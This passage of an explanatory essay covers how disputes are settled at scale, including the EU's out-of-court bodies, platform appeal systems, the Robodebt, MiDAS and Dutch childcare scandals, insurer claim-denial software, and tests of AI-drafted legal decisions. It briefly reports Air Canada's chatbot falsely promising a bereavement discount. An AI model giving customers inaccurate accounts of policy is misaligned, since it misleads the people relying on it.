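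The same caution applies to the 30% that platforms reverse internally. A company might reverse a decision because it was wrong, or because restoring a harmless post costs less than defending its removal.

### After the user wins

Users care more about what happens to the post or account than about the ruling. By one of User Rights' measures, platforms ended up handling 64.9% of cases the way the body had recommended. The rate was nearly 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they had asked for 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta.

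The body, the law and the reporting year were the same, so the companies' choices probably explain most of this difference. Meta may also face a larger share of suspension cases, which are the hardest to resolve. TikTok often ends a dispute early. User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform at the start, and the platform can reverse its decision before a ruling. Such reversals settled 35.8% of completed cases overall, more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Raphael Kneer of User Rights told the German press that TikTok had been surprisingly cooperative from the beginning.

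TikTok doesn't always comply. In March 2026 International Media Support, a nonprofit, disputed a video of a newsreader talking about Russian missiles. Someone had used AI to replace her voice and match her lips to the new words. Appeals Centre Europe found that the video broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April. This is one of the few disputes about AI content that any ODS body has described, and the bodies don't count such disputes separately in their reports.

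Appeals Centre Europe made more than 1,000 decisions on the anti-hate groups' cases but knew of only a handful that a platform had carried out.

A platform that ignores an ODS body loses little, since it only pays a fee and the user's account stays suspended. By contrast, insurers who fail to take part in a US medical-billing arbitration usually have to pay the doctor's price, which gives them a reason to answer. The DSA lists carrying out ODS decisions as one way for the largest platforms to reduce the risks they must manage, so regulators could eventually count a refusal against them, but that wouldn't restore a particular user's account.

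### Who pays, and who is telling the story

Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the system. Appeals Centre Europe and User Rights publish figures about their own work, and platforms pay their fees. Three of the five people who wrote *State of Play* work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice, and the other two work for User Rights. Appeals Centre Europe has ruled against Meta, although it began with a grant from the trust that Meta set up for its Oversight Board, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act* notes in part.

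The platforms' fullest reply is a position paper in which the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry group, complains of uneven expertise, unclear fees and rising costs (summarized in MLex, *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity*, 2025). *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) focuses on who pays. All eleven bodies are free to users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Users choose the body, so one that charged them would lose business. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it. Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator cut the fee to zero in March 2026.

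Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested outside dispute settlement in a laboratory game in 2018 and 2019. Complainants paid a fee large enough to matter and got it back only if they won, in which case the platform also paid the dispute body. Under these rules, platforms made more accurate decisions. The Commission's first draft of the DSA used this model, but the final law made the user's fee optional and small. The experiment's rulings were also binding on the platform, unlike ODS rulings. So the experiment gives little support to the system the EU adopted, though it doesn't prove that the system will fail.

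Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the fees now reward quantity over quality. I think that is half right. A platform that corrects a mistake before anyone disputes it saves one fee under either model, so it still has a reason to improve. But users no longer bear any cost for filing a hopeless dispute. Even in US medical-billing arbitration, where each side pays a fee and the loser also pays the arbitrator, doctors and hospitals filed millions of disputes and usually won. They had money to gain from each case, though, while most ODS users gain only a restored post. An ODS body also earns more if users expect to win there, but so far the bodies don't seem to accept everything for the money, since the two large ones each turn away about half the disputes they receive.

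An outside study commissioned by the European Commission supports parts of both accounts. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which the Commission published in November 2026, concludes that the system works but depends on better cooperation and clearer law. Its list of problem areas includes fees, which the platforms complain about, and the exchange of case information, which the bodies complain about. On December 4 the Commission opened a wider evaluation of the DSA that also covers internal complaints and ODS. It aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

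### Older private systems

Platforms were settling large numbers of disputes long before the DSA. eBay started working with dispute-resolution researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst because buyers would not send money to strangers without protection. eBay's system later handled sixty million claims a year, according to *Online Dispute Resolution*, a history of the field. That figure is more than a decade old, but it is about 2,500 times what Appeals Centre Europe received in its busiest year.

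eBay's disputes suited software. Nearly all of them were about an item that never arrived or didn't match its description. The buyer picked the problem from a menu, the seller got a few days to offer a refund or a replacement, and eBay stepped in only if they could not agree. Tracking numbers answered many of the factual questions. eBay could also recover the refund from the seller, so a winning buyer did not have to chase anyone.

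YouTube's copyright system is larger and leaves more of the decisions to the parties. Its Content ID software compares uploaded videos with files that rights holders supply and makes a claim when it finds a match. The rights holder usually takes the advertising money instead of blocking the video. There were about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021, and the yearly number has since passed two billion. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of the 722 million, about one in 200, and won 60% of those disputes.

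That 60% has the same weakness as the ODS rates. YouTube sends each dispute back to the company that made the claim instead of judging it. The company has 30 days to answer, and the claim lapses if it doesn't, so the 60% includes uploaders who won only because nobody replied. If the company upholds its claim and the uploader appeals, the company can demand the video's removal under copyright law. That puts a strike on the uploader's channel, and three strikes can lead to the loss of the channel. Many people with a good fair-use argument will give up a few dollars of advertising revenue rather than risk that, so the low dispute rate is poor evidence that the undisputed 99.5% of claims were correct.

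Meta created and funded the Oversight Board to review its decisions, and the Board's ruling on a post binds the company. In 2022 users sent the Board about 1.3 million appeals, and it published 12 decisions. It chooses cases that raise a question many others share, and was never meant to correct errors one at a time. Meta says it applies the result to identical posts where it can.

One of the Oversight Board's 2024 cases was about AI-made nude images of two female public figures, one in India and one in the United States. Meta had already removed the American image, and its software was finding and deleting copies. A user had reported the Indian image as pornography, but nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically, then did the same to the user's appeal. Meta took the image down only after the Board picked the case. The Board ruled that both images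 broke the rules and asked Meta to rewrite its ban on "derogatory" sexualized images around consent. A change like that can help thousands of women who never filed anything. But the user in India got a remedy by chance, because the report would have stayed closed if the Board had chosen another case.

### What the platform controls

A court has to find the defendant, get evidence from unwilling people and enforce its order. A platform already controls the account and holds the logs, so it can restore a post, delete every copy of an image or refund a buyer without anyone's permission. This is how private systems close millions of cases. An outside body without access to the logs or power over the account can do very little on its own.

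How users fare depends on whether the platform has a reason to treat them fairly. eBay needed buyers to come back, and a buyer who felt cheated could shop elsewhere. Sellers were in a weaker position, since many depended on eBay for income. Someone banned from Instagram can't take their followers to a competitor, and Meta gains little from spending ten minutes reviewing their case. Penalties for withholding evidence would change that more than another dozen ODS bodies would. For example, if a platform that failed to send evidence had to restore the account until it did, it would have a strong reason to look for the material. Some scammers would get their accounts back for a while, so the rule would need an exception for urgent risks.

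Delay is also a problem for victims of AI content. A deepfake nude can spread in an afternoon, and 65 days is far longer than the 48 hours that US platforms now have to remove one under the Take It Down Act. The ODS route suits someone whose lawful picture a platform deleted by mistake better than someone depicted in a deepfake.

The DSA's complaint rights concern information that users provide, so they probably don't cover a false accusation written by Google's own AI Overviews. The images that Grok posted on X at users' request are harder to classify, because a user typed the instruction and the platform's software made the picture. If X argued that nobody "provided" them, an ODS body would have to settle that question before considering the images, and X could ignore its decision.

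## Automated claims handling by governments, insurers and online tribunals

Benefit agencies and insurers receive far more claims than their staff can read, so many use *automated claims handling*, software that accepts, scores, pays or refuses claims with little or no human judgment in each case. The software has closed claims very quickly, but it has also taken money from hundreds of thousands of people on grounds that later proved invalid.

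### Four jobs

Software can collect a claim by asking for the facts in a set order. It can sort claims, for example by picking some for closer checks, as the US portal for medical-billing disputes now does with some eligibility questions. It can also calculate an amount, refuse a claim, or accuse someone of owing money.

| Job | Typical mistake | What the person has to do about it |
|---|---|---|
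| Collecting | The form has no box for an unusual situation | Explain it in a comment or by phone |
| Sorting | A valid claim gets extra checks or sits in a slow queue | Find out why nothing is happening |
| Calculating | The amount is wrong | Redo the sum from their own records |
| Refusing or accusing | An honest person loses a benefit or gets a penalty | Prove the software wrong, sometimes after the money has gone |

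The burden on the person increases with each row of the table. Mistakes also multiply at every level, because a program that applies a rule wrongly does so in every file it handles, while a clerk's misreading affects only that clerk's files.

### Robodebt

Australia works out unemployment and similar benefits by the fortnight, so a person's payment depends on what they earned in those two weeks. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the government took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a longer period and compared the result with what they had reported. The Federal Court of Australia's ruling in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) calls this *income averaging*.

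An invented example with simplified rules shows the flaw. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The software averages her A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed and bills her for A$5,850 that she does not owe.

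The scheme then required her to explain the difference, which could mean finding payslips from years before. If she didn't, the debt stood, and the government could take it from later benefits, tax refunds or her bank account. Staff used to investigate about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, and at its height the automated scheme was starting about 20,000 cases a week.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of about A$2,000 each. There is no single error rate, because no debt based only on averaging had a legal basis, but some recipients had in fact been overpaid. The settlement has a separate category for people whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the sum the government had taken.

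Lawyers in the social services department advised in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the law, and the proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. The tribunal that heard benefit appeals then repeatedly rejected averaging, but each ruling cancelled only one person's debt, and the department kept issuing debts to others. It stopped only when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019. A royal commission later made public thousands of documents that the lawyers in the class action had never seen.

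Those documents led to a second settlement, which Justice Jonathan Beach approved on June 23, 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation, on top of A$112 million from 2021. The New Daily (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. People who repaid some of a false debt can take A$1,750 without proving anything. Those who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Close relatives can claim if a Robodebt contributed to a person's death and that death made the relatives ill.

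The administrator expects to finish the individual payments by July 2028, nearly nine years after Robodebt ended. The administrator's costs may reach A$60 million, or A$480 per registered claimant, because people have to read the evidence this time. Ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to The New Daily, the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

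### MiDAS

After the recession, Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 (University of Michigan, 2024). In October 2013 it began looking for fraud with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost about $50 million. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when they didn't match. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If nobody answered within about ten days, the system recorded fraud, and the state could demand the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, so some people were accused of fraud over benefits from 2007.

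The automatic findings continued until August 2015. Lawyers sued that year, and state audits in 2016 showed how bad the findings were. Three error rates are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 92% | Appeals in which the fraud finding did not stand, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) |
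| 93% | False findings among those that no person had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* |
| 85% | Accusations that the agency reversed when it rechecked all 62,784 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) |

The 85% figure is the most useful because it covers everybody, including people who never appealed. Michigan is unusual in having reviewed every case. The auditors also found that in 2014 the agency did not properly notify the people it accused, which kept them from appealing in time.

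The agency refunded $20.8 million, but damages took longer. The state fought the case until 2022, when the Michigan Supreme Court held that the victims could claim money for the harm. The state then settled for $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). About 40,000 people had been accused, but a report in the AI Incident Database puts the number eligible at about 8,100, which averages roughly $2,500 each before legal fees. Only people whose money the state first took on or after March 9, 2015 qualified, because Michigan law gave them six months to notify the state of a claim and the suit was filed that September. Earlier victims got refunds but no damages. In December 2023 the agency said it would replace the computer system.

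### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch software did much less than MiDAS. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit and sent the riskiest to officials for checking, without an explanation of the score. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

Officials then applied the law harshly. A parent who couldn't document a small part of the year's childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials could also label parents as deliberate cheats, which ruled out paying by instalments. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Members of parliament, journalists and a lawyer for some of the parents exposed the cases. A parliamentary inquiry found "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the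 government resigned the next month.

How safe it is to sort claims by risk depends on what happens to the people selected. If a high risk score had led only to a phone call asking for a missing receipt, it would have done little damage, even if the model was biased.

No one has published an error rate for the model, but the compensation scheme gives a sense of scale. According to a Dutch government letter from February 2026, officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications by the end of 2025. Each recognized victim gets at least €30,000, and the average is €40,400. The government told the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) that it had paid over €1.7 billion in total, which implies about 42,000 recognized families, or six in ten applicants. About 60% of recognized families received exactly €30,000. The flat sum spared officials from calculating each family's loss, but some families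 probably received more than they had lost.

The government also cancelled public debts and paid off private arrears. Families who used every scheme received about €117,500 on average, according to another Dutch government document. Some are still claiming for further damage, and 286 parents applied in April and May 2026, after the deadline.

### Refusals by US health insurers

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch model are past cases, but the argument over insurers in the US continues. It is harder to judge because the companies dispute what their software does.

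Cigna used a program called PxDx to compare the procedure on each bill with the patient's diagnosis and mark mismatches for refusal. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported that company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. The doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, whereas spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months.

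UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving the hospital, based on earlier patients. Families sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that the prediction had replaced doctors' judgment, and Humana faces a similar suit. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. An order from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is consistent with the families' account, but stricter staff at a new contractor could also have caused it.

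In the UnitedHealth case, the court has let only the contract claims proceed. The company's coverage documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the families can argue that it broke that promise. The Cigna suit rests on a similar point, because Cigna's plans called for a doctor's evaluation, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Neither claim requires proof that the software was inaccurate. An insurer could avoid such suits by promising less, though since January 2025 California law has required a qualified clinician to decide whether care is medically necessary.

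Patients also struggle to show that software was involved. Three of the original Cigna plaintiffs lost the right to sue over PxDx after a Cigna doctor gave evidence about their claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In March 2026, the judge in the UnitedHealth case ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and on the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, but not the tool's rules, data or source code.

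No trial is likely before late 2027. The families suing UnitedHealth have until December 31, 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). In the Humana case, the last brief on whether to allow a class action is due in April 2027, under an order from the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky (2026). Cigna and the people suing it proposed a similar timetable in their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), after Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents.

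### How often insurers reverse themselves

Official data are more informative than the lawsuits about how often refusals are overturned. They mostly concern *prior authorization* (an insurer's approval of care before the patient receives it) and Medicare Advantage (the private version of the US health program for people over 65).

| | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
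|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Nursing-facility admissions, 19 Medicare Advantage insurers, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Largest Medicare Advantage insurers, 2025 | 12% | Not reported | 67% |
| Largest Medicaid insurers, 2025 | 14% | Not reported | 47% |
| Largest insurers on the federal marketplace, 2025 | 18% | Not reported | 43% |

The 2024 figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). KFF, a health policy research group, also compiled the 2025 figures, in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The 2025 figures cover only standard, non-urgent requests to the biggest companies, so the fall from 80.7% to 67% may not be a real change. The nursing-facility figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations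 Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). naviHealth handled half of those requests and refused 14%, a higher share than other contractors or insurers that did the work themselves, and 97% of appeals against its refusals succeeded. Insurers and contractors refused 40% of requests for people who already lived in a nursing home and 11% of requests for everyone else. None of the data show whether software played a part in a refusal.

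The success rate of appeals depends on which people choose to object, as do the reversal rates of the EU's appeal bodies, so the 95% is not an error rate. Critics of nH Predict have read it as one. A viral post in September 2026 claimed that the tool was wrong 90% of the time, a figure that comes from the success rate of appeals. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, pointed out that the claim was three years old.

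If an insurer refuses 1,000 nursing-facility admissions, and patients appeal 180 and win 171, nobody reviews the other 820 refusals. The share of refusals that were wrong would be 17% if all 820 were correct, 38% if a quarter of them were wrong and 99% if all were wrong. The data can't narrow this range, but 17% is hard to believe because patients would have had to spot nearly every mistake while recovering in hospital. Many wrong refusals probably stand because the patient was too ill to appeal, didn't know they could or had already paid for a nursing-facility bed.

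A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. The original request may have lacked a document that the doctor sent later. Success rates may also depend on the appeal process. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers look harder at the first appeal. The other two markets have no such automatic review and have lower success rates, which may partly reflect less careful review of appeals rather than better initial decisions.

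Insurers also profit from mistakes when few people appeal. At the nursing-facility rates, an insurer that refuses 1,000 people keeps the savings from 829 of them, minus whatever it spends on cheaper care. This doesn't show that insurers knowingly refuse necessary care, but it means they lose little by being careless. The complaints against Cigna (*Third Amended Complaint*, 2024) and Humana allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. That number seems to come from refused claims on the federal marketplace, but Humana's case concerns Medicare Advantage, where the official appeal rate is more than 50 times higher.

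### British Columbia's tribunal

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal uses software mostly to collect and sort information, which is different from using language models to draft decisions. Its questionnaire directs people to the right form and gives them basic legal information and template letters, which may settle some disputes before a claim is filed. Staff then help the two sides negotiate. If they can't agree, a tribunal member reads the evidence and writes a decision with reasons.

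The tribunal handles several thousand disputes a year, most of them about small debts and shared apartment buildings. It hears far fewer intimate-image cases, and a contested one can take months, as TR's first penalty case against X did. The tribunal's best-known decision concerned AI content. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who kept a screenshot, that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline refused to pay and suggested that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. In February 2024 a tribunal member ordered it to pay him C$812, including interest and fees, which was too little for a lawyer to have taken the case.

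Courts have mostly left the tribunal's powers intact. A judge struck down part of its authority over car-accident injuries in 2021, and the province's Court of Appeal restored it in 2022. X's challenge to its first penalty is undecided. But few people will pay for a court review over a C$5,000 debt, so a low number of reversals in small cases would be as hard to interpret as the 820 refusals that nobody appealed.

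### What separates the failures

Human involvement was not enough to prevent harm. Dutch officials checked every file the model selected, and Cigna's doctors signed every refusal. Three other features more clearly distinguish the tribunal from the systems that failed.

| | Who had to prove the claim | Did a person weigh the evidence? | How easily could someone object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The person accused | Usually not before the debt | Possible, but a win changed only one debt |
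| MiDAS | The person accused | Not for the automatic findings | Hard, because many never saw the notice |
| Dutch benefits | Parents, for every cost | Yes, under a rule that left little room | Possible, but the courts backed the tax authority for years |
| PxDx, as alleged | The patient or doctor | No, a doctor only signed | Possible, but few patients appeal |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | The person who brings the claim | Yes | Both sides can answer first; court review is costly |

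The burden of proof seems to matter most. In Australia and Michigan the state claimed money, but the people it accused had to disprove the claim, and silence counted against them. Software made this far more dangerous because it could send out accusations faster than people could answer them. A private company that filed 433,000 debt claims with the tribunal would have to prove each one, though it could still win many by default if people ignored the notice. Even then, a tribunal member would see the evidence first, and anyone who read a few hundred debts based on averaged income would notice the pattern.

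Part of the fix for the third column is to act on appeals in bulk. If 92% of appeals against one kind of finding succeed, the office should stop making that finding and recheck the old ones. Michigan did this only after a lawsuit and two audits, and the Australian government ignored its own tribunal for years.

The same mistake could easily happen again when companies screen refund and insurance claims for faked photos. Suppose an insurer runs a detector on 10,000 photos, of which 100 are AI fakes. The detector catches 90 of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the honest photos, or 198, so more than two thirds of the flagged customers are honest. If the insurer refuses all the flagged claims and one honest customer in ten objects, it hears from about 20 people and may conclude that the detector works well, while the other 178 lose their claims. If it instead asks all 288 flagged customers for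 a video call or a look at the damaged item, the checks would take a few days of staff time.

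## AI-assisted decisions and how to test their accuracy

Unlike Robodebt and MiDAS, which applied fixed formulas, a language model can read both sides' documents and draft a reasoned decision for a person to sign. In *AI-assisted adjudication*, an AI system summarizes the case, recommends an outcome or drafts the decision, and a human remains formally responsible. This could let an institution decide many more disputes, but only if most drafts are right and the person signing notices the wrong ones. Few institutions have published evidence on either point.

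### One case in the AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI Arbitrator to construction disputes in November 2025 and has since added other commercial disputes. Suppose a builder claims $30,000 from a supplier, saying its steel beams arrived three weeks late, and the supplier replies that the builder had changed the order.

Both companies must agree to use the tool, or the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The tool handles only two-party disputes that can be argued on paper. It can read a written statement from the foreman who received the beams, but if the companies need to question him, a human arbitrator will probably take over.

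The companies upload their arguments and evidence. About 20 AI agents, programs that each do part of the work, break the claim into the points the builder has to prove, such as the agreed date and the cost of the delay. They then match each point with documents. The companies check and correct the summary until they are satisfied. In The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, Bridget McCormack, then the association's president, contrasted this with appeal courts, which sometimes leave out an issue a party has raised.

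The AI then analyzes the key issues and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator edits both and signs the final version. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the issue analysis or the draft. The builder can correct a delivery date that the AI misreads, but only the arbitrator can correct the AI if it wrongly concludes that the changed order excused the delay.

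The builder also can't tell how much the arbitrator changed. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether the human review confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. The association could at least publish how often arbitrators change the AI's drafts overall. If an arbitrator leaves 99 drafts out of 100 unchanged, the drafts may be excellent or the arbitrator may not be reading the files, and outsiders could use the published rate to decide where to look.

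The American Arbitration Association advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. These figures come from early testing, which it described in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* in October 2025, before the tool had taken a case. The association has also projected that a small documents-only case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to *International Arbitration* (2026) by Akin, a law firm that spoke to the manager in charge of the tool. That would be a 40–50% cut, which is inconsistent with the advertised 20–25%. A 20–25% cut would leave such cases taking about 45 to 60 days.

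Neither estimate is based on much experience. In February 2026 McCormack said the tool had one case, because businesses had not yet written it into their contracts. The American Arbitration Association doesn't seem to have published a later count. It received 580,000 cases of all kinds in 2025, according to its publication *The World's Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions*.

In *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI*, McKinsey, the consulting firm whose AI unit helped build the tool, gives a goal of ten times the caseload capacity. That goal is hard to reconcile with the advertised savings. Even if the whole 45% cost saving came from arbitrators' time, the same arbitrators could handle only about 1.8 times as many cases (1 / 0.55). To handle ten times as many, they would have to spend 90% less time on each.

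The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 of its construction awards, according to *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). Two arbitration lawyers writing in Law360 (2025) put the number at about 1,400 and think it will be hard to find similar collections for other disputes. No collection of reasoned awards that large exists for disputes about chatbots' false statements.

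Training on past awards also complicates testing. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that the system may repeat the habits of earlier arbitrators. If those habits include a bias, a test that compares new drafts with old awards will rate biased drafts as accurate.

A party who suspects that AI decided the case has little chance of proving it in a US court. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) describes *LaPaglia v. Valve*, in which a claimant accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute with a video game company. A federal court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, so it never examined the accusation. Federal law lets courts overturn awards if arbitrators commit misconduct or exceed their powers, but not for bad reasoning, and law professor David Horton doubts that an invented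 citation alone would be enough to overturn one.

A Canadian decision set aside an arbitration award for over-reliance on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, which also raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance without a glaring mistake. In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, but the bill would not make delegation easier to detect. Since most errors that an arbitrator misses will stand, the arbitral institution has to look for them itself.

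### Judges who use AI

Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, quotes law professor Harry Surden saying that more than 60% of federal judges have used AI in their work at least once. The figure seems to come from a Northwestern University survey, which 112 of 502 randomly selected judges answered. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 51% to 69%, and judges reluctant to discuss AI may have been less likely to respond. Only about 22% said they used AI weekly or daily. AI use in state courts is even harder to measure. When a San Diego judge surveyed 135 colleagues, 10–12% replied, and most were unwilling to discuss AI.

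The federal courts' guidance on AI is looser than the bar on drafting opinions with AI that Shah and Levy describe. The courts' administrative office sent judges interim guidance in July 2025, and its director, Robert Conrad, described it to the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that October. The guidance permits judges to experiment with AI, cautions them against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, and tells them to verify whatever the tools produce. A judge who asked for a draft and then checked every line could plausibly say she had followed it. The federal courts' throughput is therefore less fixed than Shah and Levy assume, but speeding it up with AI drafts depends on the checking.

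Courts' own checks can fail to catch AI errors before a ruling is issued. In July 2025, two federal judges had to retract rulings. Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case that contained invented quotations, and Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that named people who were not in the lawsuit. Neals later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Outside lawyers found the errors in both cases, but a self-represented opponent might have missed them.

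Judges can also adopt AI errors from the parties. In March 2026, in *Campos v. Munoz*, a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties supplied. According to Saxena, the ruling puts judges on notice that they can face discipline for such failures.

China's courts have built AI further into their routine work. In 2024 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court began using a system that covers 85 steps in civil and commercial cases, from registering a claim to drafting the judgment. The Supreme People's Court had ruled out decisions by AI in December 2022 and said judges remain responsible, so the formal division of work is the same as at the AAA.

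A 2022 report in the South China Morning Post described a rule that made Chinese judges explain in writing why they had departed from the software's recommendation. Such a rule makes it easier to agree with the software than to disagree, even when the software is wrong. Chinese courts don't seem to have published error rates that would show whether this leads to more wrong decisions. India has been more cautious. Its Supreme Court moved from scattered guidance to draft regulations on AI in June 2026, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*.

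### Asking the same question again

If a model decides the same case differently when asked again, at least one of its decisions is wrong or the case has no clear answer. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme tested models for this inconsistency in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025). They turned real cases into 500 questions about which of two parties should win, then asked each model every question repeatedly with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers to about 11% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43% and Gemini 1.5 to about half.

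Rewording has a similar effect. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the law professor Jonathan Choi found that models' readings of legal texts changed with the wording of the question and the choice of model. He is probably the Choi whom McCormack let test the AI Arbitrator against human arbitrators. She told The Verge that the results were "excellent", but the association doesn't seem to have released them.

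All of those models are out of date, and newer ones can be much more consistent. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an AI judge scored 2,160 attempts by software agents to complete tasks. It gave the same verdict 98% of the time when asked twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's built-in scoring only 56% of the time. The judge's consistency doesn't show which of the two was right, and the built-in scoring could be wrong as well, so the comparison also needs verdicts from people.

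Matching the previous success rate is also weak evidence that an AI system decides cases accurately. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) compares ways of ruling on whether players' moves in a wargame succeed. Across 378 moves, the AI methods gave average chances of success within ten percentage points of one another. But two of them changed about 12% of individual outcomes compared with a rule-based method, partly through random variation between runs. A tribunal using AI could similarly report the same share of winning claimants as before while a different set of people won.

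Using AI to check AI doesn't remove the need for people either. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal and had GPT-4o grade the answers. GPT-4o roughly agreed with the human examiners about style and language, but it gave much higher marks for the use of legal provisions and the logic of the argument, even though it had been given the correct analysis. A newer model might grade better, but an institution could know this only by comparing the model's grades with those of people.

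### Stricter than the judges

The best-known tests of AI against real judges reuse earlier experiments on judges. In one of those experiments, 31 US federal judges decided an appeal in an invented war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's ruling. The judges' decisions were affected by how sympathetic the defendant was, but precedent had no clear effect. When Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same materials to GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025), the model followed precedent regardless of whether the defendant was sympathetic. Changing its instructions did not make it behave like the judges.

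*Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeats an experiment in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. The judges reached the legally correct answer 52% of the time, about the same as random guessing between the two possible answers. GPT-5 reached it every time.

People who call this greater accuracy have a good argument. Legislatures and courts make rules so that people can rely on them, and two people with the same claim should get the same result. McCormack thinks more predictable law would lead to fewer disputes. The judges' departures in the car accident case are also hard to defend as mercy, because they did not favor the more sympathetic party. They look more like mistakes or disagreement about what the law required.

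The counterargument is that the researchers decided which answers counted as correct. A real rule can produce a result that its drafters never wanted, and judges are sometimes right to resist that result. If a model had been tested in 2018 on the all-or-nothing reading of the Dutch childcare benefits law, it could have scored 100% by ordering parents to repay tens of thousands of euros over missing receipts, while a judge who refused to do so would have lowered the human score.

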